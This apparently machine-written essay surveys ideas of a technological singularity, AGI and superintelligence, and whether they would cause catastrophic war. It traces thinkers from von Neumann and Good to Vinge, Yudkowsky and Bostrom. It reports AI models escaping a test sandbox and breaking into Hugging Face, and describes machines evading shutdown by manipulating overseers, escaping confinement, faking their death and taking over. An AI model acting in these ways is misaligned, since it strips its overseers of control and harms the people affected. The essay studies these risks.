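# Fears of a technological singularity, and whether superintelligence would lead to catastrophic conflict

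## What a singularity, superintelligence and catastrophic conflict mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. Writers feared as early as the nineteenth century that machines would surpass their makers, and scientists voiced the same fear from the 1940s, as electronic computers arrived. Many of them also expected war, either among the states that build the machines or between the machines and people.

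In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted this to mean that AI can now improve itself. Three months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. He used the term slightly differently, to mean that AI is speeding up science as a whole so much that people struggle to keep up (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) observed that nobody in the debate after Altman's remark was arguing from a shared definition, because none exists.

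### Three things called a singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, sorted the meanings of "singularity" into three schools of thought in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

One school of thought focuses on accelerating change. Its core claim is that technology helps to make more technology, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few did, though people tend to expect about the same amount. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given invention, including AI, will arrive. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is the school's best-known advocate.

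The horizon school, which goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, starts from the fact that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years. It holds that once technology produces something smarter, the future will become different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, the future becomes wholly unpredictable because nobody can foresee the choices of a mind better than their own. For example, anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue. The word "horizon" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing.

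The third idea is the intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in AI ability that results when AI does the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. The core claim is only that this feedback loop exists. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and ability surges until it reaches physical limits.

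Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the strong horizon claim, that nobody can forecast what follows that arrival, and the strong explosion claim, that progress would depart from the old trend as soon as machines took over the research.

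People can and do hold one of these views while rejecting the others. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quoted by TechCentral, agrees that progress is rapid but denies that rapid progress is the singularity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) takes the intelligence explosion seriously but distrusts trend lines, because the bottleneck is finding the right algorithms and we can't infer much from faster hardware about when someone will find them. He also asks how people could improve the odds of a good outcome, which would be pointless if the strong horizon claim were true. A person could also accept only the horizon claim. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) includes biological improvement of the human brain among the routes to superhuman intelligence. One generation of such people might make the future unforeseeable even if they never produced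 a smarter one.

Vinge would not have called faster technological progress alone a singularity. He thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence, and that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches it never properly absorbed. By that standard, Clark's speech is an odd mixture. Clark uses the language of the horizon view, quoting Vinge's line about a point where old models fail, but then forecasts faster science and its benefits, which is the acceleration view.

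"Singularity" also has a strict mathematical sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite within a finite time. If the first doubling of machine speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers describes this sense but adds that physics as we know it rules out such infinite growth. The other senses of the term do not depend on this one.

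The meanings differ in what would count as evidence, which may explain why the argument of 2026 has been so hard to settle. Acceleration should show up in measures of research output. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* points out that self-improvement is a threshold someone could in principle check, since a system either is or isn't building its own successor without human direction. Crossing a horizon might leave no sign. In remarks that appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller passes the point of no return while everything nearby looks the same as before.

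### AGI and superintelligence

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a capable human. The term appeared in a paper about war before it became the name of a research field. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used it for machines that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in essentially any phase of industrial or military work. Such machines did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do jobs like running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The AI researcher Shane Legg later suggested the same term to his colleague Ben Goertzel as a book title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards.

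Later definitions vary but have much in common. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each chose their own in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The editors found that most of these definitions described a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or beyond human level, with some autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to make the idea measurable in *A Definition of AGI*. They took a well-educated adult as the standard, split cognition into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. The score is out of date, but the unevenness behind it is still instructive. Models of that time had broad knowledge but could hardly store new long-term memories.

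*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human ability is not general either, so a standard that copies it is too narrow. It favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The objection to the word "general" is fair, but for questions of war, the unevenness of an AI's abilities seems to matter more. An AI that falls well short of a well-educated adult in several domains could still find the flaws in a rival's air-defence software, so a low overall score should not do much to reassure the rival.

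Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chalmers defines it as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also defines two lower grades, AI at least as intelligent as an average human and AI more intelligent than any human, and argues that each grade would probably lead to the next. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, as Chalmers acknowledges. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, reject that assumption. The Week quotes their view that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb. They may be right, but superintelligence can still be defined without a single scale, as AI that outperforms humans nearly every time on a long list of tasks.

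Political debate blurs the two terms. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal of October 2025 against rushing to build it, describes AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition above. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 uses a much broader definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, says the term covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI. The bill also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a criterion based on danger rather than skill. Two people who both oppose "superintelligence" may therefore oppose quite different systems, one from before the supposed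 intelligence explosion and one from after it.

### Losing control and going to war

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not want. It need not be malicious or rebellious. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. By OpenAI's account, which ABC News reported, the models were looking for material that would help them complete the test. Experts in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* likewise said the models were trying to do what their prompts asked as efficiently as possible, and one of them, Jon Crowcroft of the University of Cambridge, blamed a badly built enclosure. In this mild case of misalignment, people had set the final goal, but the models adopted an intermediate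 goal that nobody wanted, breaking into Hugging Face.

A takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future, would be far more serious. It could be sudden and violent. It could also happen gradually and without violence, if people hand decisions about companies, armies and public services to machines because each step is convenient, until they can no longer take back control.

Catastrophic conflict is organised violence that kills on the scale of a world war or worse, whoever the parties are. Most of the harms listed in the *Statement on Superintelligence* fall outside this definition, including economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control. Even human extinction, which is also on the list, could happen without a war. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AGI to put biological and other weapons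 of mass destruction within reach of small groups. A deliberate attack by such a group would be organised violence and could be catastrophic, but the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory would not be a conflict, however many people died.

States could also fight a war over AI that never becomes superintelligent, which Gubrud thought the likelier course. Gubrud's paper is mainly about nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble products molecule by molecule and can copy themselves, but it held that advanced AI alone could create the same dilemmas. Military balances would shift abruptly, secret and untested weapons would undermine confidence in deterrence, and the crisis would probably end in large-scale war before the technology had matured. A big enough war would also delay superintelligence, and Chalmers lists nuclear war among the "defeaters" of the intelligence explosion,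 the events that might stop it from happening.

### The five proposed conflicts

Writers on the subject have proposed five conflicts, with different parties and different triggers.

- Preventive war between great powers. A great power is a state strong enough to fight any other, which today chiefly means the United States and China. One of them attacks the other, or its AI projects, because it expects the other's AI to make it unbeatable later on. (A pre-emptive war, by contrast, answers an attack that seems imminent.)
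- Escalation through automated advisers and weapons. Two states are already in a crisis, and machines that recommend or take military action faster than people can check it turn an incident into a war that neither government chose.
- Humans against machines. Misaligned AI resists people who try to correct it or switch it off, or it moves against them first because they stand in the way of its goals.
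- Humans against humans over whether to build superintelligence. Those who regard the project as fatal to humanity use force against those who regard it as necessary, or the builders use force to protect it.
- Machines against machines. AI systems with different owners or incompatible goals fight each other, and humans are bystanders or casualties.

These kinds of conflict can overlap. A government might launch a preventive attack on the advice of an automated system, and an ordinary war between two states might become a war between their machines.

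The evidence for these conflicts is also very uneven. Preventive war has a long human history, whereas the last conflict on the list exists only in scenarios. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University Press, describes one in which two AGI systems that are forbidden to directly harm humans destroy each other within hours. They also ruin nearly all advanced technology, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century. The dispute over whether to build superintelligence is real but has so far taken place in legislatures. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, direct the country to seek international agreements against building it anywhere. It is unclear what would happen if a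 major state refused to sign.

### A chain of questions

How likely these outcomes are depends on several questions, each of which assumes a particular answer to the one before it. Will superintelligence come at all? If it does, will it come quickly or over decades? Will one state hold it, or several, or a company, or nobody? Will the holder's rivals react with force, or consider doing so? If they do, can the two sides still reach a settlement that both trust?

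Two people can agree on nearly every step of the reasoning and still differ tenfold on the chance of war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both give superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving. Both also give even odds that it would arrive fast, that one state would hold a clear lead if it did, and that a rival would be ready to use force in that case. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, or a 10% chance of a dangerous confrontation. If one person thinks negotiation would then fail half the time and the other thinks it would fail one time in twenty, the first puts the chance of war at 5% and the second at 0.5%.

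The links in this arithmetic are not independent, since fast growth makes a single leader more likely and probably leaves less time to negotiate. Each of the five conflicts also has its own chain, so the total could still be high even if the figure for one is low.

Disagreements often concern a single step in the argument. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage both see the race to AGI as a source of danger, but they disagree about speed. Kreps fears a long period in which governments misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage fears a fast race because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Fearon accepts that AGI may come and may bring one state huge economic and military advantages, but denies that it would allow a safe first strike on a rival with a well-protected nuclear arsenal.

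Karl Mueller's paper in the same collection shows how a war could start without the earlier steps in the chain. Even if an AI-enabled disarming strike is technically impossible, leaders who believe a rival is about to become capable of one may attack to prevent it. The risk of preventive war therefore depends less on whether superintelligence will come than on whether leaders think it is coming. They could expect it when it isn't coming or fail to expect it when it is.

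## How the fear was framed from 1945 to 1982

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, by the blogger lukeprog (2012), traces the fear of superior machines to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that they would come to rule the world and called for "war to the death" against them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots win a war against humans, and only one human survives.

After 1945, mathematicians took up the subject, including several who had worked on codes or bombs during the Second World War. They were also worried about nuclear war, and the two worries often mixed. Some feared that thinking machines would lead a country into a disastrous war, while others hoped the machines would end war.

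### Von Neumann

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician, helped develop the American atomic bomb and designed some of the first electronic computers. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he asked how complicated a machine has to be before it can build another one. He argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can make only things simpler than themselves, as a lathe can make bolts but not other lathes. Above that level, an automaton could build others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself", and the process could become explosive.

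lukeprog considers this very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But von Neumann's subject was complexity and reproduction, in organisms as well as machines, and the passage contains no warning.

The word "singularity" entered this history in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. He gave the conversation one sentence, which does not mention computers or intelligence, and it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. The passage is therefore poor evidence that von Neumann expected superintelligence. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point where a function behaves so wildly that, however near one looks, it comes close to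 every possible value, so the term suits a future that nobody can forecast.

His published fears were about war. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), a *Fortune* essay, he argued that the industrial revolution had been safe only because it had room to spread. Faster transport and communication had mostly made human operations larger, because people's reaction times and habits still limited their speed. Those operations now spanned the earth. Even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. He saw "little chance of a purely passive equilibrium" between the United States and the Soviet Union. He wrote that such conditions would have led to war in any earlier century, but he thought it presumptuous to say whether they would do so before 1980.

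Computers have a small part in the essay. In the passage on automation, which Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints with notes, von Neumann described machines with 10,000 vacuum tubes and predicted that such machines would control factories and plan logistics and economies. He did not suggest there that they would outthink people. He singled out control of the climate as a future weapon perhaps worse than the bomb.

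Von Neumann did see that computers were changing the pace of war. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece from the same period, he estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945. He also warned that a defender who knew how to counter each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks would still have to counter each one almost the instant it occurred.

In the *Fortune* essay, von Neumann also rejected a ban on dangerous technology, a remedy that some legislators now propose for superintelligence. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to be separated for long, and that the military value of the harmful ones rewards whoever cheats. A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement, and an authority able to provide that could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. This argument is serious but probably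 too strong, since governments agreed in the 1970s to ban biological weapons without any such authority. The Soviet Union then secretly broke the ban, as von Neumann might have expected.

In private, von Neumann had favoured a more drastic solution. According to his obituary in *Life* magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), he urged the United States after 1945 to build stronger atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had its own. He thought that world government was inevitable but could not come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. In 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, he was still saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

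Blair does not say who heard the remark. But Ulam, who had known von Neumann for 25 years, separately remembered that von Neumann had thought a calamity soon after the war extremely likely. Ulam suspected that he had applied game theory, the mathematics of strategy he helped found, too formally and so expected history to be more rational than it is. The case shows that a brilliant and well-informed adviser could consider preventive war logical and be wrong about the danger that seemed to justify it.

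### Turing and Wiener

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid down the principles of the general-purpose computer, described how machines might learn and said they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

Turing did not predict a war. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning he gave the same year, in which he supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought our species would "feel greatly humbled".

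The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that machines could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with programs that play checkers. A simple program scores each possible move, using fixed weights for things like pieces gained and mobility, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program periodically reviews its past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the winning games. After 10 to 20 hours of this training, a checkers program could beat the person who had written it.

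Wiener thought that armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. Programmers would have to use war games, as staff officers do, and a war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. If that rule does not match what the country wants, the machine could adopt a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the nation.

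In this scenario two states fight each other, and the machine does exactly what its training rewarded, without rebelling or malfunctioning. Wiener compared the machine to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

Wiener gave two reasons why a general might not realize in time that the machine's plan would leave the country in ruins. First, the machine may act too quickly for people to respond, just as a car may hit the wall before its driver understands that it is out of control. Second, as a machine learns, its designers lose their understanding of how it reaches its conclusions, so they may lack the information they would need to step in. These reasons are convincing for a machine that acts by itself in the middle of a crisis, but less convincing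 for one that only drafts plans in peacetime, when officers have months to test the result.

Wiener also doubted that anyone could have a perfect servant. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but he held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought the domination Butler had foreseen would come nearer as machines became more capable, though he expected the human brain to remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time.

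### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good had fewer doubts that machines would overtake the brain. During the war he worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park. Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men played chess there. They also talked about intelligent machines, a subject Good returned to for almost forty years, and his view of the danger kept changing.

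*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at IBM, set out the basic argument. Once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The result would be either a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good said the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he did not explain how.

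Three years later, Good added international politics in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined researchers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but one with the infant Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than the baby's. The researchers would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a larger and cheaper successor. Science would advance rapidly, and the machines would have to give political and economic advice, partly to deal with the unemployment and overpopulation that their success would cause.

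Good wanted only one such "oracle" in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might "come into conflict". He then dismissed the most likely case, in which the first two machines were American and Russian, because they could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to join into a single machine. He suggested this as a possible route to world government. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

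The passage is half a joke, but Good did expect machines to join together, because they can exchange information much faster than a human committee and so work better as one. This explains why machines with the same aims would merge, but not why a machine serving the United States would merge with one serving the Soviet Union, or why either government would let them stay connected. Later theories of conflict between machines depend on what the machines' aims are, which Good didn't address.

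*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the essay that made Good famous, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and defined it as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the explosion he had described in his 1959 lecture would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

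The proviso is awkward because people would have to trust the machine's advice about how to control it before they could control it. Good cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and proposed valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or might make humanity redundant.

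Good's essay hardly explains why human survival should depend on the machine. Barrat thinks Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, war, pollution and other problems too complex for human minds. This is a reconstruction, though it would fit a man who had seen computers help to win a war and was writing soon after the Cuban missile crisis.

Vinge later complained that Good understood the runaway process but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. This criticism is mostly fair as a comment on the 1965 essay, but Good had already mentioned extermination in 1959, and he said more about the loss of control in 1970.

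### Why rivals would hand over power

The year after Good's essay, the writer Maxwell Cade made an argument about states that applied however docile the machine was. lukeprog quotes it at length. Cade argued that building a machine of superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and that a country that had built one would want to use it fully, including for major policy decisions. The government would then have to either restrict the machine's information, which would make its decisions worse, or in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgment.

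Cade believed that any major nation led by a superior intelligence would quickly dominate the world. So even if one country chose caution, another was sure to try such a leader, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship. The others would have to accept "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to countries that had them. He expected the process to end in a single worldwide dictatorship.

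In this account, governments give up control one after another because each fears the others, which can happen without any machine wanting power or any army fighting. The argument has two weak points. It assumes that a better adviser brings a very large advantage, although armies, factories and nuclear weapons also limit what a clever government can do. It also treats control as all or nothing, when a cabinet could follow the machine on tax policy and ignore it on war. Competition might weaken a government's ability to choose in this way, though Cade did not show how quickly.

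Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, also from 1966, tells a similar story. The United States and the Soviet Union race to develop superintelligent computers, and one of the machines improves itself until it can take control of the planet. The novel shares its name, perhaps by coincidence, with the code-breaking computers that Good had used at Bletchley Park, which were still secret at the time.

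Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, again mixed hope with alarm. He mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on international cooperation by computer, whereas Wiener had written of push-button war. Good also called for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

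In the same paper, Good explained why Turing's remedy of turning off the power might fail. The machine could begin without force, by recommending who should operate it, suggesting that they be well paid and choosing older men with no fear of losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the English workers who smashed machinery, and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

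Good's story fits well with Cade's. A government that depends on its machine to keep up with rivals has a strong reason to accept the machine's advice about staffing, and little reason to listen to people who want it switched off. Good showed how the machine could avoid being switched off, but he assumed it would want to stay on and did not explain why.

By 1982 he was less sure that people could supply the right motives at all. He observed that after 2,500 years philosophers were nowhere near solving the problems that an ethical machine would raise. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers. This repeats the 1965 proviso, except that the machine would now explain ethics rather than how to control it. It has the same flaw, because the machine's answers would be worth having only if people could already trust its aims.

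Good's last known statement on the subject is much darker. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998, he wrote a biographical note in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. After Good's death, Barrat got a copy from his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good recalled his claim that survival depended on the ultraintelligent machine and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over.

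The passage is only a few sentences long and gives no new evidence, but it shows a striking change in Good's thinking. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to bring the two countries together. By 1998 he roughly shared Cade's view that rivalry between states makes the danger hard to stop.

### Which ideas existed by 1970

Much of the later debate was in print by 1970. Good had written about the intelligence explosion, the unreliable off switch, and the idea that several machines might fight. Wiener had described a machine that pursues the wrong goal, and Cade had described a race between states that ends in rule by machines.

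These writers rarely connected these ideas to nuclear strategy. Von Neumann had wanted to attack a rival before it acquired a decisive weapon, and Cade thought a superhuman machine would be such a weapon. But neither of them, nor Good or Wiener, asked whether a state might bomb its rival's computers to stop the machine from being finished. In Cade's account, countries copy each other or submit. The writers also didn't describe a war among humans over whether to build the machine, though Good came closest with his persecuted Ludditeniks.

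They said little about why a machine with harmless goals might turn against people, or how it could hide its intentions until it was strong. Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1* had both ideas. In lukeprog's summary, a program that spreads from computer to computer learns to protect itself and gather resources, then fakes its own death to grow in secret.

Nobody in this period had much evidence, either. The most capable learning machine in Wiener's essay played checkers. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine by 1978, and later by the end of the twentieth century, and both forecasts failed. Von Neumann warned in 1955 that most first guesses about how new technology will change politics turn out to be wrong. His own essay supports the warning, since he predicted climate control and almost free energy within decades and neither has arrived.

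## How the fear was framed from 1983 to 2026

By 1982 Good and others had worked out most of the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it had no popular name and few people outside computing had heard of it. Over the next four decades the idea spread from science fiction to heads of government. People still discussed war, but usually as the reason nobody could risk stopping work on the machines, and far fewer described war as the disaster itself.

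### Vinge's forecast

In January 1983 Vinge, the novelist behind the horizon view, predicted in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity". In the passage, which appears in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he described this as a problem for novelists, who could not write realistic stories about an interstellar future run by minds they couldn't understand.

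Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines for decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In the notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) kept the same date range, which has not yet ended.

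The forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Vinge knew this made it uncertain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If the minority was right, the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and the singularity might never come.

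Vinge thought the aftermath of the singularity could be "pretty bad". Humans might go extinct, but he suggested that this might not be the scariest possibility, and pointed to the many ways people treat animals short of killing them. He imagined minds as capable as a human's but built for a single chore, with a dedication that would seem insane in a person.

Vinge argued that rivalry would keep anyone from stopping, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also used rivalry to dismiss one of the two safeguards then proposed, building rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. The other safeguard was to confine the machine and use only its answers. Vinge asked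 readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers thought a million times more slowly. A week for the jailers would give a prisoner about 19,000 years to devise "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

Von Neumann and Cade had already argued that rivals would not hold back. Vinge went further, claiming that the singularity will happen if it can, even with every government in deadly fear of it. He didn't consider whether frightened governments might agree on verifiable limits, although the United States and the Soviet Union had by then done so for several kinds of nuclear missile.

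In a talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) considered the opposite case, in which programmers never learn to write software that makes use of ever faster hardware. Large automation projects fail spectacularly, demand for better chips disappears, and by 2040 old enthusiasts are asking where the singularity went. War becomes a leading danger after this failure, though it isn't the cause. Vinge thought that a return to mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it, was very plausible, and that with environmental stress added it could end civilisation. He recalled that between 1970 and 1990 tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without any political decision to use them.

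Vinge still called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" future. He therefore feared both the arrival of superhuman machines and a long human future without them, though readers of only the 1993 essay could easily miss this.

### Heirs, mergers and giving up

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to the future that Vinge feared. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that machines would be humanity's descendants and would replace it. He also described how a person might join them. A robot surgeon would scan the brain layer by layer and replace each layer with a computer simulation, until the mind was running on a machine.

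In *Robot* (1998), Moravec compared the succession to the joining of North and South America, after which northern mammals drove many southern species to extinction. He argued that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to humans without a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and other necessities. He hoped that laws would require robot companies to behave well and would provide humans with a comfortable retirement.

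The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines instead. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, by which time tiny robots in the bloodstream would link brains to far more powerful computers. If humans and machines merged, there would be no separate sides to fight each other. This hope depends on timing, because AI that arrived before those robots would face unenhanced humans.

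In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Kurzweil that superintelligent AI, molecular robots and uploaded brains might exist in a century, but were less likely than enthusiasts supposed. He also argued that they were no reason to neglect war, poverty and disease in the meantime. His doubts about AI have held up less well than his doubts about the rest. AI has advanced much faster than the technology for joining it to brains, which makes the merger of humans and AI that Kurzweil predicted look less likely.

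Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion from the same predictions. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he described how a conversation with Kurzweil had alarmed him. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. An atomic bomb needs rare materials and a large state programme, but these technologies might need only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could use them for what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

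Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up certain lines of research. He argued that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had been at war with a dangerous enemy, while his contemporaries had no such excuse and were following curiosity, habit and profit. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent, and he wanted intrusive inspections and an oath for scientists.

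The precedent was weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme, which was public knowledge by 2000. Kurzweil answered that only a totalitarian state could enforce relinquishment and that the work would otherwise move underground. His objection applies more to biological research, which a small laboratory can do, than to the most advanced AI, which now needs enormous and conspicuous data centres.

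The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a world war between people who wanted godlike machines and people who did not, but most people in the debate assumed that argument or competition would settle whether such machines were built.

### From "singularity" to "superintelligence"

Yudkowsky, who classified the meanings of "singularity" in 2007, began as an enthusiast. As a teenager in 1996, he wrote that humanity's duty was to create something smarter than itself. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring the singularity about sooner. At the time he believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and act on it.

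Yudkowsky abandoned this belief over the next few years and came to think that a mind could be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, so a machine would care about people only if its builders knew how to make it care. His institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned from hastening superintelligence to warning about it. In Good's time the worry was mainly that people would lose control of the machine. Yudkowsky now argued that successfully building superintelligence would by default lead to human extinction, even without an accident or an enemy. His later writing describes humanity losing so suddenly that it hardly has time to fight.

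Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He largely dropped the word "singularity", complaining that people used it in many confused senses and that it had acquired "almost millenarian" overtones. "Superintelligence" named a kind of machine, so readers could ask who would own it, what goals it would have and how anyone might control it. Bostrom also examined races between projects to build it and whether the leader could dominate the rest. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, read the book that summer and told his followers that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

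### The comparison with religion

Bostrom had reason to avoid the older word "singularity", because critics had long compared the idea to a religious prophecy. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) mocks it as the Rapture for nerds, after the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful out of the world before its end. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci found the main elements of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in Moravec and Kurzweil: a corrupt present world, a perfect world soon to come, and new bodies in which believers will enter it.

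A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* called the singularity a worthy addition to a long tradition of thinking about human transcendence. Most of that tradition had relied on prayer, moral conduct or mental discipline, while the newer version, "techno-transcendentalism", relied on machines.

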